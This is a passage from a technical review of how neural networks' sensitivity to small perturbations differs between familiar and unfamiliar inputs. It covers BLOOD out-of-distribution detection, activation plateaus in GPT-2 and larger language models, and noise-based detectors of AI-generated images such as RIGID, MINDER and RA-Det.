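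Which layers work best depends on the dataset. With RoBERTa on SST, the last layer gave an AUROC of 0.728, while averaging over the layers gave 0.506, no better than guessing. On AG News the average did better, with 0.775 against 0.620 for the last layer. Someone with only the weights has no obvious way of knowing which version to trust. Results also varied with the seed, and the last-layer AUROC on SST had a standard deviation of almost 0.10 between RoBERTa runs.

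### Smoothing and sharpening

According to Jelenić and colleagues, fine-tuning makes a classifier's layers less sensitive to changes in their input when the text is familiar, and mostly leaves their sensitivity unchanged when it is unfamiliar. On harder tasks, they say, the larger changes to the network also make the layers more sensitive for unfamiliar text.

The evidence comes from running the same texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. The representations of training texts changed most in the upper layers, and those layers also differed more in steepness between familiar and unfamiliar text. ELECTRA's last layer changed the most and became much flatter for familiar text.

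Jelenić and colleagues also calculated the chance that fine-tuning moved the representation of a random familiar text farther than that of a random unfamiliar one. For ELECTRA, this chance, averaged over the layers, was between 77% and nearly 100% on all eight datasets. For RoBERTa, it was 67% to 91% on four datasets but only 34% to 56% on BigPatent, Amazon reviews, film genres and newsgroup posts. They take this as a sign that learning these four tasks also changed how RoBERTa processes unfamiliar text.

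However, a layer can move representations without becoming steeper. If it started adding the same constant vector to every representation, it would move them all without changing its Jacobian. The direct evidence for sharpening is that RoBERTa's BLOOD scores on unfamiliar text were higher after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews than before. Difficulty is also hard to define here. Jelenić and colleagues estimate it by how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the help of a model that learns along the way. By that measure Amazon reviews are easier than SST, yet RoBERTa's representations of unfamiliar text moved relatively more when it was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

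A better test of the idea is to make a task easier and see whether BLOOD gets worse. Jelenić and colleagues cut three of the datasets down to two classes each and fine-tuned the models again.

| Dataset | RoBERTa: all classes | Two classes | ELECTRA: all classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigPatent | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.967 | 0.717 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.932 | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |
| Film genres | 0.852 | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.914 |

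BLOOD got worse in five of the six cases, while the confidence baseline improved in all six. But BLOOD's drops were large only on BigPatent, and the two-class BigPatent results varied a lot between seeds (standard deviations of 0.10 for RoBERTa and 0.16 for ELECTRA).

The explanation also fits RoBERTa better than ELECTRA. With two classes of patents instead of nine, the chance that familiar text moved farther rose from 56% to 95% in RoBERTa, as one would expect if unfamiliar text moved little in an easier task. In ELECTRA it rose only from 93% to 97%, yet ELECTRA had the largest fall in AUROC. Removing classes also reduced the BigPatent training set from 20,792 texts to 7,410, so with the same ten passes through the data, the models got about a third as much training. A two-class task with the original number of examples would separate the effect of fewer classes from the effect of less training.

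Tests on image networks support the account of which layers change. In a vision transformer pretrained on other photographs and then fine-tuned, the last-layer score had AUROCs from 0.891 to 0.996. In convolutional networks trained from scratch, where Jelenić and colleagues think more of the learning happens in lower layers, its AUROCs were between 0.14 and 0.51. Averaging the score over the layers of these networks gave AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.87.

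The failures may have a simpler explanation. In the paper's notation, the last layer produces the logits, and in these convolutional networks it is linear. A linear layer has the same Jacobian for every image, so its score could vary only through estimation noise, and its AUROC should be about 0.5. Six of the eight results are within 0.01 of that. This doesn't explain the other two, 0.14 and 0.24, which come from one of the two architectures with pictures of bean leaves as the unfamiliar images. Reversing the score direction would have worked quite well in those two cases.

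### New topics and new sources

One Billion Word sentences differ greatly from patent summaries, so Jelenić and colleagues also tried unfamiliar texts that were closer to the training data. To test a semantic shift, they trained on half of the twenty newsgroup topics and tested on the other half. BLOOD scored 0.616 with RoBERTa and 0.625 with ELECTRA, below the confidence baseline's 0.695 and 0.632.

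To test a covariate shift, which they call a background shift, they trained classifiers on the sentiment of film reviews and tested them on Yelp reviews of businesses, where the labels are still "positive" and "negative". BLOOD got 0.627 and 0.594, ahead of every other method. The confidence baseline got 0.543 and 0.430, so with ELECTRA it rated Yelp reviews as more familiar than film reviews. Both classifiers were more accurate on Yelp, probably because its reviews are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion. A detector that relies on confidence can't identify text as unfamiliar if the text is easy to classify.

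Jelenić and colleagues conclude that BLOOD detects a new background better than a new class, but this is true only relative to competing methods. BLOOD's own AUROCs are about equally low in both tests, and for ELECTRA the new class was slightly easier to detect.

The Yelp test also shows that text length alone can't explain BLOOD's higher scores. One Billion Word sentences scored higher than patent summaries and are much shorter, but Yelp reviews scored higher than the film review sentences even though they are longer.

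An independent test confirms the score direction and the weakness on new classes. Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, fine-tuned a small sentence encoder on some classes of a dataset and used the others as unfamiliar text. The last-layer version of BLOOD scored 0.66 to 0.72 on newsgroup posts and 0.70 to 0.74 on questions from bank customers. It scored 0.871 on CLINC150, which contains requests to a digital assistant and a separate group of out-of-scope requests. These scores are all well above 0.5, but BLOOD came last among the methods in each of these tests. Even the confidence baseline scored 0.964 on CLINC150. On AG News, with three of the four topics as familiar text, BLOOD roughly matched the confidence baseline, scoring 0.862 against 0.861.

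### Steep layers and turning representations

BLOOD and the forum post disagree about which texts should score higher, but both could in principle be right about the same network, because ‖J‖² leaves out the projection P and the length of h. Suppose a layer gives a familiar text a representation of length 10 with ‖J‖² = 50, and an unfamiliar text a representation of length 20 with ‖J‖² = 100. BLOOD would correctly rate the second text as less familiar. If all of the movement is perpendicular to h, the cosine sensitivities are 50σ²/200 = 0.25σ² for the familiar text and 100σ²/800 = 0.125σ² for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar representation turns more, as dkirmani predicts.

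This probably matters little inside RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Their layers end with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the activations so that every representation has nearly the same length. Noise therefore barely changes a representation's length, and the two scores should mostly agree for any one layer. The Llama models instead normalise a copy of the representation at the start of each computation. The representation itself can still vary in length, so the scores could differ more.

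The two methods also differ in where the noise enters. BLOOD's last-layer version considers a small change just before the last layer, whereas the forum post's method adds noise to the input, and the effect passes through many layers. Suppose the earlier layers magnify a small change tenfold for a familiar text and twofold for an unfamiliar one, and the last layer then halves the first change and leaves the second as it is. The last layer is more sensitive for the unfamiliar text, but a change at the input ends up 5 times as large for the familiar text and only twice as large for the unfamiliar one. A direct comparison of the two methods would require adding noise to the word vectors that enter the network and measuring the angle at a later layer, which Jelenić and colleagues didn't do.

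### Larger language models

The evidence from larger, generative models is indirect. In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder (2024), two of BLOOD's inventors, studied models of up to 7 billion parameters. They added a Jacobian-based training penalty that makes each layer respond less strongly and more evenly to small changes in the word vectors. The models became more accurate on new text from the same tasks, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy better. The benefit was larger when the penalty used a separate set of unlabelled texts. Making layers respond less around familiar text therefore seems to help these models, but the study measured performance on familiar tasks and doesn't show how the layers respond to unfamiliar text.

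Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a pattern that resembles BLOOD's. They trained Llama 2 on simple arithmetic word problems and tested it on ten other sets of mathematics problems. Up to about the 20th of its 32 layers, the representations changed little from one layer to the next. The changes then grew, but they soon became small again for familiar problems and stayed large for unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has largely finished its reasoning on a familiar problem by then. However, they measured how far each layer moves a representation, not how strongly the layer responds to a small change in its input, and a layer can move every representation a long way without being sensitive to such changes.

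It is also unclear what "unfamiliar" means for Llama 2, because its original training data are secret. Wang and colleagues partly relied on a substitute, counting a set of problems as unfamiliar if the base model couldn't solve them. This confuses difficulty with familiarity, since a model may have seen many hard problems that it still can't solve. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text as blurry for models trained on text from across the web. Its method also uses changes in activations between layers, but it trains a small additional model to recognise the usual transitions, so it needs examples of the texts that should count as familiar.

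## GPT-2 and the stability of real internal states

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed one vector inside a language model rather than the input text. A sizeable change had little effect on the later layers when the vector came from real text, but even a small change affected them when it was a random vector with similar statistics. If we count real activations as familiar and random ones as unfamiliar, this agrees with the flattening account and not with the forum post.

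### Rotating a vector inside GPT-2

GPT-2 small has twelve layers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Heimersheim and Mendel gave the model ten-token snippets of web text and changed the last token's vector between the first and second layers. They measured how this changed the twelfth layer's output and the model's next-token predictions.

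They drew their random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so the same numbers tended to vary together as in real activations. This matters because GPT-2 reacts much less to a push in a direction chosen uniformly at random from all 768 dimensions. They pushed each vector by moving it towards another random vector, either in a straight line or by rotating it without changing its length.

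With rotation, the predictions from real activations barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Heimersheim and Mendel call this flat stretch an *activation plateau*. The predictions from random vectors started changing immediately. A 40-degree rotation moves the tip of a vector by 68% of its length, far more than the tiny perturbations that the small-noise formula covers.

### Three measures of the effect

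They measured the effect in three ways. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the next-token probabilities before the push, pᵢ, with those after it, qᵢ:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

If there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037. If they change to 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.116, so doubling the shift roughly triples the divergence. The other two measures are the Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity between the late-layer activations with and without the push.

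KL divergence can make a response look flatter than it is. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that the KL curve was step-shaped even when they changed the activations just before the model converts them into predictions, where no layers remain to dampen the change. Cosine sensitivity has a similar problem, because its curve starts out flat even if the representation turns at a steady rate. Turns of 5, 10 and 20 degrees give values of 0.004, 0.015 and 0.060.

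Euclidean distance doesn't have this built-in flatness. Giglemiani and colleagues found that, under Euclidean distance, a plateau is a gentle, roughly straight slope followed by a steep rise. The difference between real and random vectors is better evidence than the shape of any one curve, because both kinds of vector are measured the same way.

### Error correction or correct behaviour

Heimersheim and Mendel expected plateaus because of a theory that networks represent each concept, or *feature*, as a direction in activation space. In GPT-2 small, only 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so if the model has more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. This is called *superposition*.

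Overlap between feature directions creates false readings. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 and the first feature is present at strength 1, a later layer that reads along the second direction will get 0.1 even if the second feature is absent. A unit that outputs zero for readings below, say, 0.3 would remove this error. The theory predicts that networks need some such *error correction* to stop false readings from building up.

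Error correction would also absorb most random pushes. In 768 dimensions, a random push typically has about 1/28 of its length along any given feature direction, so a push of length 5 would change each reading by about 0.18, below the threshold in this example. Heimersheim and Mendel suppose that a real activation contains roughly 100 active features out of about 20,000, so nearly all features start inactive. A random vector may leave many more features close to their thresholds, where a small push can switch them on or off.

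A commenter on the post argued that the result could be explained without superposition, by much the same reasoning as for flattening in image classifiers. On this account, a model that predicts text well has to make similar predictions for similar texts, so training rewards stability around real activations but not around random ones.

Heimersheim agreed that this sounded reasonable but replied that it doesn't explain how the model stays stable. He also said that when they perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between the real and random conditions disappeared. If the plateaus arose only when the model turned activations into probabilities, the difference should have remained. The layers in between must therefore cause much of the damping, which is consistent with either explanation.

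In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the damping in the larger model GPT-2 Large to its MLP blocks, which process each token separately, rather than its attention blocks, which move information between tokens. They gradually changed one real activation into another and froze the output of one type of block at its average value. Freezing the MLP blocks eliminated the plateaus, while freezing the attention blocks had little effect. The plateaus became flatter with each additional layer between the change and the measurement, and the MLP blocks' Jacobian norms peaked at the plateaus' edges. Thresholds in the MLP blocks could correct errors from superposition, but any other learned stability might well arise there too.

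### Pushing along feature directions

If the network corrects errors, a push concentrated on a few features should cross their thresholds sooner than an equally long push spread over thousands. Heimersheim and Mendel seemed to confirm this when they found that plateaus were shorter toward another real activation than in a random direction.

That result has not held up well. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that the direction from activation A to activation B is B minus A, so a push along it also removes part of A. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations, real and random pairs had almost the same effect. Heimersheim noted on the original post that he was less confident in the finding about directions. The plateau finding is more reliable, because the pushes from real and random starting points used the same kind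 of direction.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) devised a better test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They found candidate feature directions by comparing activations for pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then compared pushes along a single direction with pushes along mixtures of two. If the model corrects errors feature by feature, a push along a mixture should have to be larger to leave the plateau, because it only partly matches each feature.

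They summarise the result with an exponent p. For two equally sensitive directions, the sideways push needed along an equal mixture, divided by the push needed along either direction alone, is

√2 × 2^(−1/p).

This ratio is 1 when p = 2, so the mixture has no disadvantage there, and it approaches 1.41 as p grows. In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for concept directions, so an equal mixture had to go about 5% farther. The median for random directions was 2.02. Exponents for concept directions also stayed above 2 in five other models and when the researchers measured the response by cosine distance.

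The effect is consistent but small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think it would be larger if they knew the model's true features, and a toy network with known features did give exponents of 3 to 3.4. They also acknowledge that the plateaus could reflect some other kind of learned robustness. The test is good evidence that models treat certain directions specially, but it doesn't establish that this causes the plateaus.

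### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied what happens between plateaus. They interpolated linearly between two prompts' activations after the first layer and measured how far the final activations moved. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

One pair of prompts described a house that "was very" and a house that "was in". The output stayed close to the first prompt's output for a while, then jumped to the second's and stayed there. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output barely changes *stable regions*. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. They take this as a sign that both activations lie in the same region.

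The regions appear large. A path between two dissimilar prompts usually crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of individual units switched sign. Counting switches, as Novak and colleagues did in image classifiers, would give a much higher estimate of how often the network's behaviour changes.

Training creates these regions. Janiak and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts and found almost straight curves in models with random weights. The jumps were sharper later in training and in larger models. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

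Janiak and colleagues divided each distance by the total distance between the two prompts' outputs, so their curves show where along the path the output changes but not how much. If all the change happens in the middle fifth of the path, the slope is 5 there and 0 elsewhere, whether the outputs are close together or far apart. Sharper jumps therefore don't necessarily mean that real activations became less sensitive in absolute terms, because a larger model's output could still move farther overall.

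### Activations built from learned features

Because a random vector differs from a real activation in many ways, Giglemiani and colleagues made a closer imitation using a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Real activations in GPT-2 small had about 21 active features on average. To make a synthetic activation, they replaced each of these features with another that is active about as often and kept the original strengths. In a more careful version, they also matched the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

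They then pushed real, synthetic and random activations towards random targets and counted the steps until the final activations had moved a fixed distance. Real activations took the most steps. The more careful synthetic activations took about as many as the random ones, and the simpler synthetic activations took fewer.

The autoencoder's imperfections don't seem to be the reason, because real activations still had plateaus after the autoencoder reconstructed them. A plateau evidently depends on which features occur together and how they are arranged. This is relevant to familiarity because the synthetic activations consist of features the model uses, in combinations it may never have encountered.

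### Speed and length in newer models

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that local sensitivity in a single layer couldn't separate natural activations from synthetic ones with matching statistics. They used models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rotated an activation slightly, and measured how fast a layer's output moved. The speed was about the same for both kinds of activation, although we might expect it to be lower for natural ones if their surroundings are flatter.

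Two other measures could distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones. One was the change in an activation's length as it passed through a layer. Natural activations usually grew longer, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer in each model, this difference separated natural activations from random ones of the same mean and covariance with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. It was much less useful at the worst layers, and in Qwen's last layer it was no better than guessing.

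The other measure compared pairs of activations. When Finlayson and colleagues rotated one natural activation into another and followed the result through several layers, the output changed slowly near both ends and quickly across a barrier in between. Pairs of synthetic activations lacked this barrier. Its height distinguished natural activations from the same kind of random vector with AUROCs of 0.938 to 0.984.

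The same sideways movement turns a longer vector less, so cosine similarity might separate natural from synthetic activations where speed doesn't. Finlayson and colleagues didn't test this.

### Unusual inputs and memorised ones

Random vectors are an extreme case of unfamiliar input. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that their plateau result may only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". A poem in a rare dialect may be unfamiliar to a model, but the model's own first layer still turns it into an activation, which probably has many ordinary features and could have a plateau too. None of these experiments compared plateaus around familiar text with plateaus around unfamiliar but meaningful text. Fine-tuned text classifiers offer more direct evidence, since their layers tend to respond less to familiar text.

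Work on image classifiers suggests that stability also varies among familiar inputs. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) added noise to the activations throughout a network and recorded how much noise reduced the original prediction to half of the runs. A typical photograph of a horse kept its label under noise that changed the label of an unusual one to "bird" or "airplane". On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, images that the network could classify only by memorising them changed label under the least noise. Ren and colleagues measured changes in the predicted class, which depend on nearby decision boundaries. They did not measure how far the representation turns.

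Memorised text may also be sensitive to noise. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the attention heads of language models with and without added noise. Similarity recovered less for memorised sequences than for others, so the memorised ones were more sensitive. If this also holds for noise in the input, a detector that treats a strong response as a sign of unfamiliar text could mistake memorised passages for unfamiliar ones.

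## Telling photographs from generated images by adding noise

Most of the evidence so far comes from measures that only resemble cosine sensitivity. Some detectors of AI-generated images use cosine sensitivity itself, on far more images than the forum post's four. They usually rely on the assumption that adding noise to a photograph changes the output of an image encoder trained on photographs less than adding noise to a generated image does. If photographs are the familiar images here, this assumption agrees with flattening and contradicts the forum post. However, it holds only for some amounts of noise, and generated images differ from photographs in texture as well as in familiarity.

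### How RIGID works

RIGID, the detector by He and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to an image and runs both versions through DINOv2. It calls the image generated if

cos(f(x), f(x + λδ)) ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the representation of image x, δ is noise with a standard deviation of 1, λ is the noise level (σ in the small-noise formula) and ε is the threshold. The standard setting is λ = 0.05, or about 13 gray levels. If ε were 0.9, an image with a similarity of 0.95 would pass as a photograph, and one with a similarity of 0.81 would not.

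The method tested by He and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.867 at telling ImageNet photographs from images made by nine generators. The results ranged from 0.721 for DiT, one of the more realistic generators, to 0.939 for BigGAN, an older one. For bedroom photographs from the LSUN collection and images from seven generators, the average was 0.877.

The effect depends heavily on the encoder. It was weaker in ResNet-50, which was trained on class labels, and in CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. He and colleagues suggest that these two encoders mostly represent the main object, while DINOv2 represents the whole scene. Tsai, Ko and colleagues (2024) confirmed the gap in *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models*, using two generators from GenImage, a benchmark that pairs ImageNet photographs with generated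 images. The large version of DINOv2 scored 0.926, a vision transformer trained on labels scored 0.680, and CLIP scored 0.590.

He and colleagues also offer a proof that RIGID compares gradients of the similarity, averaged over the noise. This explanation doesn't work for small noise, because similarity is highest when there is no noise, so its gradient there is zero for every smooth encoder and every image. The small-noise formula explains the score better.

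In their tests, moderate changes to the noise level made little difference. Average precision, another measure of how well a score ranks images, stayed at 80% or more up to λ = 0.17. Replacing the Gaussian noise with three other kinds at the same level changed average precision by less than one percentage point on average. They concluded that RIGID isn't sensitive to its settings.

### The order reverses as the noise grows

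A June 2026 audit by Zhou and Wang contradicts that conclusion. They took 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage, with 100 from each of seven generators. They measured similarity at the sixth and final layers of a smaller version of DINOv2, using four noise levels. The table gives the AUROCs for the final layer. Values below 0.5 mean that the photographs tended to be *more* sensitive than the generated images.

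| Generator | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| BigGAN | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| GLIDE | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Midjourney | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| VQDM | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Wukong | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

At σ = 0.01, photographs were more stable than images from every generator. At σ = 0.05, RIGID's standard setting, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, a related model, were more stable than photographs. At σ = 0.3, this was true of images from every generator except ADM. At that noise level, a detector with the forum post's score direction would get 0.85 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, far better than RIGID's direction gets on that generator at any noise level.

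With 100 generated images and 800 photographs, the AUROC of a score that carried no information would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The 0.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the lowest noise level could therefore easily be due to chance, and Wukong's 0.44 is only about two standard deviations below 0.5. The reversals for these two generators at σ = 0.3 are far too large to be due to chance.

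The mean similarities show how the order changes for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Noise level σ | Photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| 0.3 | 0.389 | 0.650 |

In the first row, the photographs' cosine similarity is only 0.0004 higher than that of the generated images (0.9952 against 0.9948). From each row to the next, cosine sensitivity rises about 11-fold for the photographs and about 8-fold for the generated images, so the photographs become the more sensitive group. Even the weakest noise in the audit is well beyond the linear range that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, so we can't tell from the audit which group has the larger Jacobian.

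The order also depends on layer depth. In the sixth layer at σ = 0.05, it reversed for Wukong and VQDM (0.40 and 0.48) but not for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.52). At σ = 0.3, this layer had three reversals instead of six.

Other researchers have found the same problem. Zisman and Shaham (2026), in *RealStats*, show an example in which photographs have higher similarity than generated images at one noise strength and lower similarity at another. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested RIGID on images from 34 generators, most of them recent. Its average AUROC was 0.536, and its AUROC was below 0.5 for 14 of the generators.

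### Ruling out errors and file formats

A sign error in the code could also produce an AUROC below 0.5. Zhou and Wang rule this out because they used one formula for all the images, so a wrong sign would have reversed the results for every generator. In all 21 comparisons at the three noise levels for which they report averages, the AUROC was below 0.5 exactly when the generated images had a higher mean raw similarity than the photographs. A second run with separate code and fresh noise gave nearly the same scores (a correlation of 0.989).

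File formats were a more serious concern. GenImage's photographs are JPEG files, which discard some fine detail, and its generated images are PNG files, which don't. Zhou and Wang saved all the images again as high-quality JPEGs and repeated the test at σ = 0.05. The AUROCs barely changed, at 0.40 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.44 for Wukong. This control isn't perfect, because the photographs had been compressed twice and the generated images only once. Still, if the file format had caused the reversal, one would expect re-saving the images to have weakened it.

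Zhou and Wang tentatively attribute the reversal to smooth textures. Stable Diffusion generates a compressed version of an image, which a decoder expands into pixels, and the decoder's output is locally smooth. They suggest that this smoothness makes the images more stable than photographs once the added noise exceeds camera sensor noise. Images from ADM, BigGAN and VQDM contain stronger fine-grained artefacts, which a little noise may disrupt.

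Smoothness doesn't obviously make a representation more stable. Hepburn and colleagues found that perceptual metrics tended to have larger responses for more probable images, which are often smoother. DINOv2 may behave differently, but then smoothness alone doesn't explain the reversal. One could test the decoder's role by passing photographs through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, which would barely change their content, and measuring whether their representations become more stable. The effect may be small, since *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector based on the features of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, as largely insensitive to the traces that such a decoder leaves by itself. However, that detector uses the features directly, not their response to noise.

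### Whether photographs are the familiar images

DINOv2 learned from photographs, so generated images may be unfamiliar to it. Tsai and colleagues hypothesise that the encoder represents real images more stably because it has captured their distribution. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*, give a more detailed version of this argument. Training without labels rewards an encoder for giving similar representations to a photograph and to altered copies of it. The encoder therefore learns to ignore these alterations in natural images, but has no such training on images slightly outside the natural range. This is a form of flattening that doesn't need class boundaries. Zhang and colleagues add that newer generators produce images closer to the natural range, which would help explain RIGID's poor results on images from recent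 generators.

Familiarity can't be the only reason DINOv2 responds less to some images than to others, because the order reverses as the noise level changes. How familiar a Stable Diffusion image is to DINOv2 doesn't depend on how much noise we then add. Familiarity may still influence the response to small amounts of noise, with something else determining it at larger amounts.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar these generated images are. GenImage's creators prompted the generators with phrases such as "photo of" followed by an ImageNet category, so the images match the photographs in subject and differ only in look, which is a covariate shift. As a control, Zhou and Wang scored each image by its distance in DINOv2's representation space from the five nearest of 1,000 other photographs. The AUROC was only 0.57, so by this measure the generated images were hardly more unusual than the photographs.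 The control is weak because ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and a random sample of that size contains about one photograph of each. An unfamiliar input can also have an ordinary representation, as Li and colleagues showed with dogs.

Texture is the main alternative explanation. Tsai and colleagues blurred images slightly and measured how much the pixels changed, without using a neural network. Images with more fine detail change more. For faces from the generator CollabDiff, this score had an AUROC of 0.986. For ADM and VQDM it was 0.221, so images from these two generators had less fine detail than photographs. The score involves no training data, so it can't reflect familiarity, yet it separated both groups from photographs quite well.

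However, the encoder also contributes to the detection. When Tsai and colleagues measured the effect of the blur in DINOv2's representation instead of in pixels, the AUROC for ADM rose from 0.221 to 0.640. Blurring changed ADM's images less than photographs in pixels, but more in representation. The size of the pixel change can't explain that result, although DINOv2 may still be reacting to some other aspect of texture.

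Photographs aren't all equally typical either. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* introduces RACE, a detector that combines noise sensitivity with other evidence. With one fixed threshold, it wrongly flagged as generated 2.2% of the photographs from LSUN, 4.0% from MS COCO, 7.9% from ImageNet and 9.1% from Open Images. The researchers had used all of these collections except Open Images to build the detector, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the difference. But the false alarm rate also varied among the other three, and was almost four times as high for ImageNet as for LSUN.

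None of these studies trained the same kind of encoder on generated images and checked whether the order reverses, which would separate familiarity from texture much better.

### Blur and fine-grained noise

One response to RIGID's failures is to change the perturbation. Tsai and colleagues found that noise works poorly on faces. On faces from Midjourney 6, RIGID scored 0.446 and a slight blur scored 0.787. Across 16 sets of generated faces, blur averaged 0.867 and RIGID 0.735. Noise did better on GenImage's more varied subjects, scoring 0.812 to blur's 0.539.

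Their detector, MINDER, applies both perturbations and keeps the smaller response, on the idea that a photograph should be stable under at least one of them. If a photograph has a cosine sensitivity of 0.02 under noise and 0.10 under blur, and a generated image has 0.08 and 0.09, MINDER gives them scores of 0.02 and 0.08, so the photograph's strong response to blur doesn't raise its score. MINDER also compares the blurred image with a sharpened one instead of the original. It averaged 0.820 over faces and general images, against 0.771 for noise alone.

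MINDER still relies on photographs being more stable than generated images, so it can't correct for cases where the reverse is true. In Sonoda and Srinivasan's test on 34 generators, MINDER and RIGID both averaged 0.536.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the perturbation. In *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched CLIP's layers for the one that best separated photographs from generated images. With an out-of-focus blur, layer 13 of 24 reached an average AUROC of 0.930 on GenImage, while Gaussian noise reached only 0.674. In this setup CLIP did better than DINOv2, the reverse of what He and colleagues found with noise and final representations. The search requires labelled examples of both kinds of image.

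Sonoda and Srinivasan use the same version of CLIP and the same layer, but score images in the opposite direction. They remove the broad patterns from Gaussian noise, add the remaining fine-grained noise to the image, and call the image generated if its representation changes little. They reason that photographs contain varied fine detail, which such noise disrupts, while generators produce a narrower range of detail. The average AUROC was 0.972 on GenImage and 0.881 on the 34 generators where RIGID and MINDER performed close to chance.

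In layer 13 of CLIP, photographs respond much less than generated images to blur and much more to fine-grained noise. The photographs are equally familiar to CLIP in both cases, so familiarity is probably not the main cause of both results. A difference in fine detail could plausibly affect the responses to blur and noise in opposite ways. Within this one layer, either prediction about cosine sensitivity can look right, depending on the perturbation chosen.

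### Learning the perturbation

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RA-Det*, don't choose a perturbation by hand. They train a network to produce one for each image, within a size limit, while leaving the encoder DINOv3 unchanged. Part of the training loss is

max(0, s_gen − s_photo + 0.1),

where s_gen and s_photo are the average similarities for generated images and photographs in a batch. If these are 0.90 and 0.95, the loss is 0.05, and it reaches zero once photographs are ahead by at least 0.1. A classifier then combines the change in the representation with the representation itself and with traces of fine detail in the pixels.

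Wang and colleagues trained RA-Det on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from one generator, ProGAN. Its accuracy averaged 93.5% across 16 generators, compared with 77.2% for RIGID. Accuracy fell to 86.1% when they replaced the learned perturbation with Gaussian noise, and to 85.7% when they removed the measures of change. Measuring change under Gaussian noise therefore added only 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy achieved with the other two kinds of evidence.

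These results are good evidence that a perturbation with this effect exists and works on generators not used to train the detector. They aren't evidence that photographs are naturally more stable than generated images, because the training loss rewards perturbations that produce this difference. Training with the two similarities swapped in the loss might produce perturbations under which generated images are more stable.

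Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the greater stability of photographs as universal and connect it to memorisation by generators. They consider how much farther, in average squared distance, small noise moves the representations of generated images than those of photographs. They prove that this gap is at least

(ε²/n)(Δ − B√(M/2)),

apart from terms that vanish faster as the noise shrinks. Here ε²/n is the variance of the noise in each of the n pixel values, and B is the largest value that the encoder's squared Jacobian norm can take. Δ is how much larger that norm is, on average, for slightly noisy copies of the generator's training photographs than for ordinary photographs. M is the KL divergence between the noisy copies and the generator's output, and it is small if the generator largely reproduces its training data. With Δ = 1 and B = 10, the bracket is 0.5 for M = 0.005, so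 generated images must respond more. For M = 0.5 it is −4, and the theorem tells us nothing.

M is infinite for Stable Diffusion. A noisy copy of a photograph can be any arrangement of pixels, but the decoder can't produce most arrangements because it builds each image from 48 times fewer numbers than the image contains. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the family of generators for which Zhou and Wang found the clearest reversals.

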